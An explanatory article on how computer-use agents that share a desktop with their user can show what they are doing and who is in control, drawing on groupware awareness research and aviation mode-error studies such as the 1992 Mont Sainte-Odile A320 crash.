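# How computer-use agents can show people what they are doing on a shared screen

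## How agents and people share one screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. It can therefore work in programs that have no API (an interface through which one program can call another). GitHub (2026), which added such an agent to its Copilot assistant in October, lists older programs of this kind among the agent's uses. The agent often runs on its user's own machine while the user is working there too. The two then share a display, and may also share a pointer, a keyboard, a clipboard and signed-in accounts.

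Suppose an agent has to copy 200 invoices from a mail program into an accounting form while its user writes a report on the same machine. At 30 seconds per invoice, the job takes 100 minutes. If each invoice needs five actions (open the message, fill in supplier, date and amount, press Save), the agent performs 1,000 actions. The user wants to watch almost none of them, but wants to know if they start going wrong. Without any added signals, how much the user can see depends on how the agent works and how the two share the machine.

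### The agent loop

Computer-use agents work in a loop in which they observe the screen, decide what to do, act, and observe again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the steps. The developer's program sends the model a task and 17 tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking at a coordinate, typing and zooming. The model replies with one or more tool calls. The program carries these out in order and sends the results back to the model (an image for a screenshot, a short "OK" for most other actions). This repeats without user input until the model replies with text alone.

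The model can return several actions in one batch, such as clicking a search box, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot, and it doesn't see the result until that screenshot. If one action fails, the program skips the rest of the batch and reports which actions it did not run. When a person must approve risky steps, Anthropic advises developers to put that check before each action, because one batch can complete a whole multistep operation. In the invoice job, a single batch could fill in three fields and press Save, so a wrong amount would already be in the accounts by the next screenshot.

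Besides taking screenshots, an agent can read the accessibility tree, a desktop operating system's structured list of the windows, buttons and text fields in each program. Screen readers use the same tree to describe software to blind people. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex works mainly from this tree and falls back on screenshots and simulated clicks. Cua, which develops software that connects models to real desktops, supplies the tree to list what the agent can act on and a screenshot to cover what the tree omits or gets wrong. An agent and a person using the same accounting form may therefore have rather different information about it.

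### Four ways to divide the machine

In foreground operation, the agent works in the front window, usually with the person's own pointer and keyboard focus (focus determines which window receives typing). Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version of the coding agent Claude Code, describes an agent that takes over the machine. It hides the user's other apps, leaving only the approved ones and the terminal visible. The user sees a macOS notification that Claude is using the computer, along with the key that stops it. The hidden apps come back when the agent finishes its turn. Only one session can control the machine at a time. A user at the desk could hardly miss these changes, but could also hardly write a report on the same machine if the agent worked for 100 minutes.

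An agent avoids that problem by working in the background, in windows that are covered, hidden or on another desktop, without moving the person's pointer. According to Anthropic's help page for its desktop app, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard alone, generally waits if the user is typing, and asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen.

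The separation has limits. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) promised that several agents could work on one Mac without interfering with the user's work "in other apps", which leaves out any app that the user and an agent are both using. If the report writer stops to answer a message in the mail program from which the agent is reading invoices, the two can interfere with each other again. The accompanying documentation, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, advises people who want to keep browsing to have the agent use a different browser. It also lists clipboard state among the things the agent can interact with, and a desktop normally has one clipboard, which the user and agent would share.

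An agent can also work within a browser tab. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes two ways to do this, in a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app or in the user's regular Chrome, including sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser keeps its own state. Anthropic's *Desktop application* makes the same distinction between a browser pane with a clean profile and a Chrome extension that shares the user's logins. A tab at least keeps the work in a fixed place that the user can return to. In the user's own browser, though, websites may treat the agent's clicks as the user's.

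The strictest way to separate the agent's work from the user's is to give the agent its own screen. Anthropic recommends that developers use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) or a similar container, and its reference set-up renders the agent's desktop on a virtual display. Some products move the work off the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), people have been able since August to sign in to some websites in a cloud browser, hand over a task and step away. The agent cannot interfere with the user's typing there, but the user cannot see the work unless a program sends over a picture of it. For the invoice job, the mail account would also have to be reachable from that other machine.

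| Arrangement | Pointer and keyboard focus | What the user sees if nobody adds a signal | What agent and user still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the desktop | The agent uses the user's own | The agent's window in front, usually with the pointer moving | The whole desktop |
| Background windows | The user keeps both | Often nothing; changes in any window that happens to be uncovered | Programs, files, accounts, clipboard |
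| Browser tab | The user can keep both for other work | The page, when its tab is in front | Logins, if the browser is the user's own |
| Separate session or virtual machine | Each has its own | Nothing | Accounts and files that the user hands over |

Products mix these arrangements within a single task. Claude in Cowork first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and finally the screen. The invoice agent might fetch every message through a connector, without opening a mail window, and use the screen only for the accounting form. A user who watched the screen for the full 100 minutes would then miss the email half of the job.

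### How background input reaches a window

Background input bypasses the path a person's click takes, in which the operating system finds the window under the pointer, delivers the click to it and usually brings it to the front.

One way is to operate a control through the accessibility interface. The agent asks the accounting program to perform the Save button's "press" action instead of clicking where the button appears, and it can set a text field's value the same way. Bridge's *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, a technical account from the maker of another such agent, explains that the program handles these requests internally, so its window doesn't have to be in front and the pointer doesn't have to move there. Cua documents equivalent mechanisms for macOS, Windows and Linux. Browser tools can act on a web page's structure, also without taking focus.

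Where a program exposes no usable controls, the agent can send mouse or keyboard events to one window or program rather than to the whole desktop. This is more fragile than using controls. Bridge reports that many programs check whether their window is active and may discard the click if it is not, so the agent's software has to make the window active without bringing it forward. On Linux desktops that use Wayland, a newer display system, there is no general way to send raw input to other windows, and Cua's software rejects such requests because the text might land in the wrong program.

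Some programs still need to be in the foreground. According to Cua, these include games, canvas programs such as the 3D editor Blender, and programs that keep checking whether they have focus. For these, Cua's software raises the window, delivers the input and then restores the program that was in front. If the accounting form were in one of these programs, it would flash up over the report 200 times or more, and whatever the user typed in those moments could end up in the form.

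An input can also reach a program without having any effect. Cua's software counts an action as confirmed only when it can read the change back through the accessibility interface. Web content and some desktop programs built on browser technology can return a value that they never applied, and Cua labels such results "unverifiable". So an indicator that lights up whenever the agent sends a click would be poor evidence that the form had saved the invoice.

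None of these methods requires a second pointer. The agent cursor is a second pointer that software draws on the screen to mark where the agent is acting. Bridge calls the one in OpenAI's product "visual theater". That is a fair description of the mechanism, since the invoice would still go through if the cursor appeared late, in the wrong place or not at all. It is a less fair description of what the cursor does for the user, who may have no other sign that anything is happening.

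In Cua's tests for background actions, an action passes only if it changes something in the target program without changing the focus, the stacking order of the windows, the real pointer or the front program. By this standard, good background input leaves the user's view of the desktop undisturbed. If the accounting form is uncovered beside the report, the user may notice its fields filling up with no pointer near them. But if the report covers the form, the agent can transfer an entire invoice from one program to another with nothing visible on the screen, and the user will know about it as it happens only if someone has built a signal for it.

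### From visible takeover to background work

Sharing a screen with an agent is a recent problem. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) writes that the first version of Anthropic's agent, tested in 2024, ran only inside a virtual computer with a few sandboxed programs and a limited browser. According to *Claude Code Can Now Run Your Desktop* (2026), Anthropic brought the agent to people's real desktops on 24 March 2026 for macOS and ten days later for Windows. People who used these early desktop versions gave up control of the pointer while the agent worked.

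OpenAI released background computer use for Codex on macOS on 16 April 2026. A MacStories reviewer tried it immediately and dealt with email while Codex scrolled and clicked through three programs with parallel cursors and compiled a report from them. Another task, installing and testing dozens of small automations, was still running after six hours. The feature is appealing because users don't have to sit and watch tasks like these, which few people would do.

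Anthropic followed with a Mac-only release on 3 September, described by Gangwar (2026) in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. Hall, in *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*, welcomed it, saying that computer use is "a lot less helpful" when the agent takes the cursor. Background work is now the default in Anthropic's desktop app on macOS 15 or later, and users who prefer a takeover have to choose a setting called "Full control". For these users, the takeover, which nobody could overlook, went from standard behaviour to an optional setting within one year. Anthropic's instructions for the command line still describe the takeover.

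Windows is behind macOS in support for agents that work in the background. OpenAI brought computer use to Windows on 29 May 2026, and The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reported that it runs on the active desktop, moves the pointer and cannot work in the background while the user carries on in the same session. OpenAI paired the release with remote control, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* quotes its suggestion that people "keep steering" from a phone, which suits a computer its owner cannot otherwise use while the agent works. Anthropic also offers computer use on Windows but describes background work only for macOS. Cua's software already delivers background input on Windows, so the operating system does not seem to be the obstacle, and the gap may well close.

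The range of users is widening too. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the Codex app has become the general ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents for healthcare software. For now, a designer has to plan for agents that take over the display and agents that work out of view, because the same invoice job may run the first way on one colleague's Windows laptop and the second way on another's Mac.

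### Terms for what the user needs to know

An activity indicator is any signal that shows a person that the agent is active, where it is acting, or what state it is in. Examples include the agent cursor and the notification that accompanies a takeover.

A mode is a state of the system that determines what an input does or who is in control, such as "agent acting" or "waiting for you". For example, the Esc key ordinarily closes a dialog, but during a Claude Code takeover it stops the agent and the dialog never receives it. A person has mode awareness when they know which mode the system is in and what it will do next in that mode.

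An ambient signal is one that a person can notice without focusing on it or stopping other work. A small "87 of 200" in the corner of the display would be an ambient signal for the report writer.

Oversight is a person's ability to know what the agent is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. How quickly the person must act depends on the work. For example, if the agent starts to misread amounts at invoice 40 and the user looks up ten minutes later, 20 wrong entries are already in the accounts.

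## Showing where the agent is acting and what it is doing

Two people sorting papers at the same table can see, without asking, who is there, what the other is doing and where, and what has just changed. They can usually tell what will happen next, too. People lost most of this when they began sharing documents over networks, and in the 1990s researchers worked out what was missing and how software might replace it. The problem is harder with an agent on a shared desktop, because there is no person at the other end whose movements the software could transmit.

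### What people keep track of

*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) calls this knowledge "workspace awareness", a person's current understanding of how someone else is interacting with a shared workspace. (Groupware is software in which several people work on the same material.) The framework is meant for groups of two to five people around a flat surface such as a whiteboard, who keep moving between individual and joint work. It divides awareness into elements that correspond to simple questions. The right-hand column below applies them to the invoice job.

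| Question | Elements | What the report writer may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Presence, identity, authorship | Is an agent running? Which one? Did it fill in this field, or did I? |
| What? | Action, intention, object | Is it typing or saving? For which invoice? In which field? |
| Where? | Location, gaze, view, reach | Which window is it in? What is it reading? How much can it see, and what can it change? |
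| How and when? | History of actions, objects and events | How did this amount get here, and when? |

Reach, meaning what someone can change, is easy to overlook. Gutwin and Greenberg point out that people can sometimes change things they cannot see. Similarly, an agent working on the accounting form may also have access to the whole mail account.

The framework deliberately leaves out the future, because people have to infer what a colleague will do next. That reason applies less to an agent, because its software stores the next action, and sometimes a whole batch of actions, before carrying any of them out. A designer can therefore show on the screen what the agent will do next.

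People learn what others are doing in three ways. Consequential communication is what they learn from watching someone's body as they act. In an example Gutwin and Greenberg borrow from Donald Norman, an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing-gear lever, and the first officer sees this without consciously paying attention. They also cite a study in which pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at a partner's display while the partner was operating it. Feedthrough is what people learn from seeing an object change. At an air traffic control centre in Calgary, the departures controller could not monitor everything the arrivals controller did, but could see aircraft change from "approaching" to "landed" and infer the rest. Intentional communication covers speech and gesture, including running commentary addressed to nobody in particular, such as "I'll move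 this over here".

### What is missing when software acts without a body

A person who saves an invoice moves a pointer across the form, slows down near the button and presses it. An agent that triggers the button through the accessibility interface makes none of these movements. In *Design for Individuals, Design for Groups*, Gutwin and Greenberg (1998) examined a milder case, in which people in shared software used menu commands and keyboard shortcuts instead of dragging objects. Often, the more powerful a command was for the person using it, the less the others could see. When someone pressed Delete, for example, an object vanished almost instantly, with no movement beforehand to warn the others.

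Feedthrough still works as long as the window is visible, because the user can see the fields of the accounting form fill up. But it doesn't show who filled them, since an amount that the agent typed looks exactly like one that the user typed. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes the same problem in the AI tools of Google Docs and Overleaf, an editor for scientific papers. Co-writers can't see when someone is prompting the AI, and they can't tell its text from text that a person wrote.

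Reading leaves even less trace on the screen, because the agent can read an invoice from a screenshot or the accessibility tree without changing anything in the mail program. A colleague looking at the wrong line of an invoice may point at it, but if an agent mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date, nobody can see the error until the wrong date appears in the form. Placing a cursor on the message would not help much, because a screenshot captures the whole window and there is no point of gaze for the cursor to mark. Outlining the text from which the agent took each value would be more useful, but the software could do this only if the model's output included where the value came from.

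For human groups, Gutwin and Greenberg proposed adding artificial signals to replace the lost ones. Their later framework sorts such signals along two dimensions. A signal can be situated, appearing where the action happens, or separate from the workspace. It can also be literal, reproducing the movement itself, or symbolic, like an icon or a line of text. They favour situated, literal displays, which let people use skills they already have from working side by side, but a person has to be looking at the right part of the workspace to benefit. A literal display of an agent's action can be partly made up, since the software may have only sent a command to a button, with no movement to reproduce.

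### Cursors, highlights, borders and step lists

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, mapped the choices open to designers of these agents. They reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, revised their list with eight practitioners, and had 20 people do tasks with a mock agent that a researcher operated. Their taxonomy has four categories and 21 subcategories. One category, the explainability of the agent's activities, covers the visibility of actions, their description, the agent's reasoning, a preview of the next step, the plan, and the agent's running status. The sessions with the mock agent turned up no further subcategories, which makes the taxonomy a good checklist. It does not establish which choice works better, since that depends on what each one can convey.

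An agent cursor shows that an agent is present, which window it is in and which button it is heading for. Its motion draws attention, so people can follow it with little effort. MacStories reports that the cursor in Codex wiggles when the model is thinking. If it stayed still, people couldn't tell whether the agent was thinking, waiting for a page to load or no longer working. The Codex cursor also takes playful paths and gets its colour from the desktop wallpaper, which is charming but gives no information about the task. A cursor alone doesn't show what the agent typed or whether the program accepted it.

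An agent's cursor is hard to show when another window covers the one the agent is working in. *Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) explains that Cua's software draws the cursor on a transparent layer that stays near the target window in the stacking order. If a report covers the form an agent is filling in, it can therefore cover the cursor too. Drawing the cursor above every window would keep it visible, but it would then appear to be clicking on the report.

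Highlighting the target, for example with an outline around a field, is more exact than showing a cursor, which can rest near the border between two fields. Drawing the outline requires the positions of the control's edges. The accessibility tree can provide them, but an agent that clicks on a coordinate in a screenshot gives the software only a point.

A click is instantaneous, so a marker, such as a ring that spreads from the point and fades, gives people time to see where the agent clicked. The marker doesn't show what the click did, and there may be no click to mark when the agent sets a field's value directly.

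To show what the agent is entering, a designer can add a label beside the field that repeats the text. This helps where the field is narrow or the text appears all at once. But the label can hide a neighbouring field, or show a supplier's bank details in larger type on a display that other people can see. Gutwin and Greenberg had the same problem with menus hiding other content in shared software, and addressed it by showing a colleague's open menu as an outline containing only the item under the pointer.

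Google's Chrome browser uses coarser signals for its agent, auto browse. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*, the tab in which the agent works has a glow around it and a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, and a notice in the top right corner of the window shows that the agent is active. The badge and notice help someone who is looking at a different tab. None of these signals shows whether the agent is reading or typing, or which field it is using. Marking one tab may also make the agent's reach seem narrower than it is. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent works across the user's open tabs and may use data from connected apps.

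Chrome adds a list of steps in a side panel. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a work log that details each step as the agent takes it. The log serves the same purpose as the running commentary at the table. It can include actions that don't show on the screen, and people can read it when something else covers the page. But reading takes more attention than seeing a pointer move. The invoice agent performs ten actions a minute, so a complete list would reach 1,000 lines by the end of the job. One line per invoice would be readable, but it would leave out the detail people need to notice a value going into the wrong field.

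A display that is separate from the workspace should also let people act on what it shows or go directly to it. Gutwin and Greenberg found that people had trouble acting on what they saw in early versions of an overview map, which was only a picture. They then let users move objects within the map. Chrome's more limited version is a "Switch tabs" link beside each task, which takes the user to the page where the agent is working.

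### Experiments on pointers and overview maps

Some of the clearest data on such signals come from people working together. In *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability*, Gutwin and Greenberg (1998) asked 20 pairs to work on pipe networks in a shared drawing space four times as wide and four times as high as the screen. Each person scrolled independently, so partners often could not see each other's work. Everyone had a small overview map in a corner of the screen. For ten pairs, the map showed only the person's own view, and objects on it updated only after a move was complete. For the other ten, it also showed the partner's view, the partner's telepointer (a copy of their mouse pointer), and objects as they moved.

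In one task, a person with a paper plan led a partner to ten places that needed welding. In another, a person who could see only the map directed a partner in adding six sections of pipe. Pairs with the richer map finished both tasks significantly faster, and in the welding task they also used fewer words to give directions. The richer map made no difference in a third task, where one person copied a structure as the partner built it. People did not rate any of the tasks as easier with the richer map, but after trying both maps, all 38 people who stated an overall preference chose it.

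The recordings suggest why the richer map helped. The partner could follow the leader's rectangle on it, whereas leaders using the basic map had to describe each joint in words, often at length. The directing task most resembles a user steering an agent whose window is out of sight, and there the live position let people say "move to the left, stop" instead of describing a destination. The two maps differed in three ways, however, so the telepointer's own contribution is unknown. The pairs also worked together with their full attention, so the study did not test whether someone like the report writer could concentrate on something else and still notice an error.

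*It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three text editors with AI suggestions, one of which gave the AI a visible cursor. Forty-eight people wrote a short essay with one of the editors, 16 people to each, and then briefly tried the other two. The first editor offered suggestions on request, and the second offered them unprompted as the person wrote. The third also offered them unprompted, but its cursor moved through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter. Some participants found it useful to know where the AI was working, and one said this let them keep writing in a different section. Others lost their train of thought, paused to see what the cursor would do, or felt watched. One person found the cursor jarring at first and then stopped noticing it, which helps people concentrate but makes it harder for them to supervise the AI.

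On a questionnaire about the AI as a communication partner, the editor with unprompted suggestions and no cursor scored 64.7 on average. Adding the cursor raised this to 77.4, about the same as the 76.3 for suggestions on request. The researchers describe this gain as approaching significance (p = 0.05), but with 16 people per group it is only suggestive. The software also chose the cursor's "reading" movements at random from patterns modelled on human editors, while the model received the whole text, so people who felt that they could see what the AI was reading were partly mistaken. Designers would do better to move an agent's cursor only when the agent is really acting at a particular place on the screen.

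Showing the agent as a figure instead of a cursor has mixed results. In *Exploring Avatar-Based Representations of Desktop Analytical Workflows for Asymmetric Collaborative Visual Analytics* (2026), 18 people in virtual reality followed a partner working at a desktop computer. A figure that stood still and pointed at things guided their attention better than a cursor did, but one that walked up to each object got in the way of the data and distracted them. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) uses a floating character whose position shows the agent's current focus on a design canvas. A canvas has room for such a character, but on a dense accounting form even a small one would hide some of the fields the user needs to check.

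### Changes that happen unseen

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, even a large one, when something hides the movement that would normally draw the eye to it. A glance elsewhere or a flicker of the whole screen can hide that movement if it happens at the moment of the change. The viewer then has to compare the screen with a memory of how it looked before, and that memory usually holds much less detail than people think.

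The invoice job creates both conditions. If the accounting program clears the form after each Save, the redraw hides any single change within it. And if the report writer looks down at notes for a minute, they see no movement at all. When they look up, the form is full again with a different supplier, date and amount, and no field stands out because every field has changed.

One way to make instantaneous actions easier to notice is to make their visible effects last longer. In their paper on individuals and groups, Gutwin and Greenberg describe a deleted object that swells up and then fades away, and a text flag that appears briefly before an object disappears. They present these as design techniques, without an experiment measuring how many more deletions people notice. They also acknowledge that the animation comes after the action, so it can explain a deletion but not prevent it. Timing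 is harder when an agent sends actions in batches. If it fills in three fields and presses Save within one second, four one-second animations will either overlap or fall behind the form. A trail (a fading line behind the cursor) might at least show the order in which the agent filled in the fields.

Stretching the animation doesn't help someone who looks away for longer than it lasts. Sound can reach that person, and Gutwin, Schneider and colleagues explore it in *Chalk Sounds* because a visual display works only for someone who can see it and attend to it. But few people would want to hear 1,000 clicks while writing a report. The software could instead leave a lasting mark. The 2001 framework includes colouring objects by author, which here would mean tinting each field the agent has filled. The tint could stay while the user is busy in another window and fade only after they return to the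 form. Once the program has cleared the fields, though, the tint no longer helps, and the user depends on a record of what the agent did.

### Marking the target before the click

A preview shows what the agent is about to do, so that the user can prevent it. Liang and colleagues' examples are an indicator on the element the agent will click next and a short text description. The agent has to wait while the user looks, so previews make the job longer. A half-second pause before each of the 1,000 actions adds more than eight minutes to the 100-minute job, and a one-second pause adds almost 17. A one-second pause only before each Save adds 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

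The delay's usefulness depends on what a person can do during it. Half a second is long enough to see which field lights up, but hardly long enough to read an amount, compare it with the invoice and reach for the stop key. Waiting five seconds before each Save would add the same 17 minutes as waiting one second before every action, and would probably be more useful, because the completed form would stay still while the person checked it and any mistake in it would not yet be in the accounts. If another window covers the form, the person can't check it, so the software might as well skip the delay.

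When the model returns several actions in a batch, the software can preview them all in one pause instead of pausing before each action. If a batch contains three invoice entries and a click on Save, for example, the software can mark all four targets and show the values beside them. The user then sees the whole invoice as the agent is about to enter it.

### An amount in the wrong field

Suppose the form has a Tax field next to Amount, and at invoice 40 the agent enters the amount, 480.00, under Tax. The writer happens to glance at the form, which is visible beside the report. The device determines what the writer can learn from that glance.

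| Device | What the user sees | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cursor | A pointer resting on Tax | Only if the user knows what the agent meant to enter |
| Highlighted target | An outline around Tax | As for the cursor, but with no doubt about the field |
| Click marker | A brief ring on Tax | Hardly; it shows no value and soon disappears |
| Typed-text label | "480.00" beside Tax | Yes, if the figure looks too high for a tax |
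| Glowing tab or window border | The same glow as before | No |
| Badge | The same badge as before | No |
| Step list based on the model's description | "Entered amount: 480.00" | No; the line looks correct |
| Step list based on the field that received the text | "Entered 480.00 in Tax" | Yes, to anyone who reads the line and knows the figure is the amount |
| The form itself | Tax filled in, Amount empty | Yes, until the program clears the form |

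If a model mistakes the Tax field for the Amount field, it will describe its action as entering the amount, and a step list built from its descriptions will repeat the mistake and make the step look correct. The software can avoid this by taking the field's name from the accessibility tree when the text is entered. If the agent has only a screenshot and a coordinate, the software can't look up the name, and showing a picture of the field would be safer than describing it.

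To spot this mistake, the user needs to know both the value and where the agent is entering it. Devices that show only one leave the user to work out the other, which is a good reason to use a highlight and a text label together. The user would also need to see the invoice to catch a wrong amount in the correct field, such as 4,800.00. If the report covers the form, the step list may be the only device in the table that could reveal either mistake.

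### Several agents, and actions with no place on the screen

If three agents shared the invoices and each kept to the same pace, there would be an action on the desktop every two seconds on average. Showing which agent is acting would then matter more than showing that one is. Cua's software gives each agent its own cursor, Bonacci writes, and the parallel cursors in Codex also distinguish the agents. A label such as "invoices 1 to 67" would be more informative than a colour, because the user wouldn't have to remember what it stands for. Chrome can run several tasks at the same time. It puts an icon on a tab to show that the agent is using it, and the link from the task to its tab shows which job the agent is doing there.

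Gutwin and Greenberg note that a close-up window shows only one colleague's work, so a larger group needs more windows. An overview map covers everyone, and in their earlier studies, one that took up about an eighth of the main view was worth the space. Agents working in different programs have no common canvas for such a map to show, so the nearest substitute is a list of each agent's name, current program and job.

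The same list can show actions that have no place on the screen. When the invoice agent fetches its messages through a connector, there is no screen location for a cursor to mark. Liang and colleagues' taxonomy includes whether and how an agent calls other tools as part of describing its actions. In a comparable case from Gutwin and Greenberg, shared systems were organised as separate rooms, and a participant list could show which room each person was in. A connector can be listed like a room, with an entry such as "Mail: reading message 40 of 200".

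Changes made through a connector are harder to show than reading. If the agent archives each message after entering it, and the mail program is open, messages disappear from the inbox with no pointer near them. A user could easily mistake this for a fault or their own error. A tag at that spot would explain the disappearance, but the agent's software would first have to find the message on a screen it was not using. If it cannot, the entry in the list should identify the message and what happened to it, since "used Mail" would not tell the user where to look.

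## Showing who is in control

A user who can see where the agent is acting may still not know what will happen when they press a key. Esc may stop the agent or close a dialog, and what they type may go into the report or the accounting form. The result depends on the mode, and much of the evidence on how people lose track of modes comes from airline cockpits.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

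A person makes a mode error when they misjudge the situation and do something that would have been right in the situation they had in mind, such as turning the ignition key when the engine is already running. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) takes this definition from Donald Norman. A user makes a mode error if they press Esc to close a dialog and stop the agent instead, or if they type the next sentence of a report into an Amount field.

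An automation surprise occurs when software does something that a person did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. A mode error is a common cause. In a word processor, a mistake about the mode does no harm until the user acts, but automation that keeps working by itself can cause harm while the user does nothing. For example, someone who believes the agent is paused when it is running may not check on it, and in five minutes it enters ten invoices.

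### Why pilots lose track of modes

Studies of airline pilots in the early 1990s pointed to three features of cockpit automation that make modes hard to follow.

Pilots can lose track of which automation mode is active, partly because there are so many. They had at least five methods for changing altitude, each with its own rules, and the signs of which one was active were spread over several displays. Modes can also change without a command. The automation may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep it within safe limits. An ordinary input can also change the mode as a side effect. On the Airbus that crashed at Bangalore in 1990, choosing a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target put it into a descent with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

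The remaining feature is weak feedback. The cockpit showed the mode as an abbreviation, and the pilots had to work out from it what the aircraft would do over the next few minutes. In a simulator test of 20 pilots, 65% did not realise during an abandoned take-off that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines. Only four managed the automation correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some pilots also entered a new target without activating a mode that would use it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. A user could make the same mistake with an agent by typing "skip the Berlin invoices" into the chat and assuming that the instruction applies to the batch already running.

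*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* found mode problems in four airline accidents involving highly automated aircraft. It divides these problems into difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what the automation does in that mode, and predicting what it will do next. A label such as "Active" only helps people identify the mode. "Entering invoices in the background until you stop it" helps with all three, but takes longer to read.

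### Two descent modes in one window

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), but the approach called for about 800.

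The autopilot could control a descent by vertical speed, in feet per minute, or by flight path angle, in degrees. Pilots set either value with the same knob and read it in the same window. The captain had worked out an angle of 3.3 degrees for this approach. The window would show that angle as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The digits were three times as large as the letters that named the mode. The button for changing modes was some distance from the knob, while an identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude units.

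The Commission thought the captain probably set 3.3 while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. He may have forgotten to change modes, pressed the wrong button, or meant to use vertical speed but entered the angle from the briefing. The investigators could not establish which of these happened. They thought a fault in the control panel was very unlikely.

The descent lasted almost a minute, and the crew had several chances to notice it. When a mode changed, a white box appeared around its name on the main display for ten seconds. People can see a box appear out of the corner of their eye, but they have to look almost straight at the letters to read them. If the captain had pressed the wrong button, the crew would have had to notice that an expected change had not happened. The main display did not show the target value for the descent. Its guidance bars were centred because the aircraft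 was doing exactly what the autopilot had instructed, and pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well. The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes to counter the rising airspeed, apparently without asking why it was rising. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway.

An agent's list of successful steps is like the centred bars. If the agent is working in last year's accounts, it can enter every invoice without an error, and a row of green ticks will show only that it is doing what it set out to do.

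The Commission acknowledged that its judgements about the displays were subjective. It also faulted the crew's cross-checking, but did not expect better training to rule out another such lapse. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, it asked for the target value to be shown on the main display, unambiguous units in the shared window, and a clearer difference between the symbols for the two modes. The window was later changed to show "-3300" in full, according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the crash by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

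The regulator also quotes a certification condition for the A320's autopilot, which required an indication of the active mode and did not count the selection button's position as that indication. Agent software similarly needs to distinguish the selected setting from what the agent is doing. Anthropic's "Full control" setting records how the user wants the agent to work, but it doesn't show whether the agent is using the pointer now.

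### What pilots look at

Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tested whether pilots notice mode changes on a display that is in front of them throughout the flight (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. Three times during the flight, the experimenters artificially changed a mode on the display, twice for pitch and once for the automatic throttle.

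The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as airspeed, much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, and often missed changes the automation made. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, cites the published study, led by Sarter, as evidence that looking at an indication may not ensure that a person understands it.

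These were trained professionals whose job included watching the automation. A report writer has less reason to look at a small icon in the menu bar, so the sign for a mode that affects typing should appear near the text cursor or across the whole display. To test the sign, a designer can stop people mid-task and ask where their next keystroke will go. Asking only whether they saw the sign would miss people who saw it but didn't understand it.

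### A mode held by a foot

Sellen and colleagues compared a visual sign of the current mode with a physical one in a simplified version of the text editor vi, where the same letter keys move the cursor in one mode and insert text in the other. Twelve experts and twelve people new to the editor inserted a word at 75 places in a text. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped until they clicked a number on its screen, so they repeatedly had to return to the editor and recall its mode.

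Each person worked under four conditions. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while inserting text, and the whole screen either turned dark pink during insertion or stayed white. The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors. The switching method accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors and the pink screen for 4.1% to 4.8%, depending on how strictly the researchers counted errors. People also resumed work sooner after an interruption when they used the pedal, but the pink screen had no such effect.

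The researchers tested whether the advantage came simply from using a foot. Fifteen experts used the keyboard, the held pedal and a latching pedal, which they pressed once to start inserting and again to stop. The held pedal produced the fewest errors. On the stricter count, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, so the advantage came from the continuous effort of keeping the mode active.

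Sellen and colleagues also report an experiment by Monk (1986) in which giving keystrokes a different sound in each mode cut mode errors by a third. They point out that the sound comes only after the person has pressed a key. On a screen shared with an agent, it could still limit the damage. If the first keystroke that goes to the accounting form sounds different, the writer may stop after a few characters instead of finishing the sentence.

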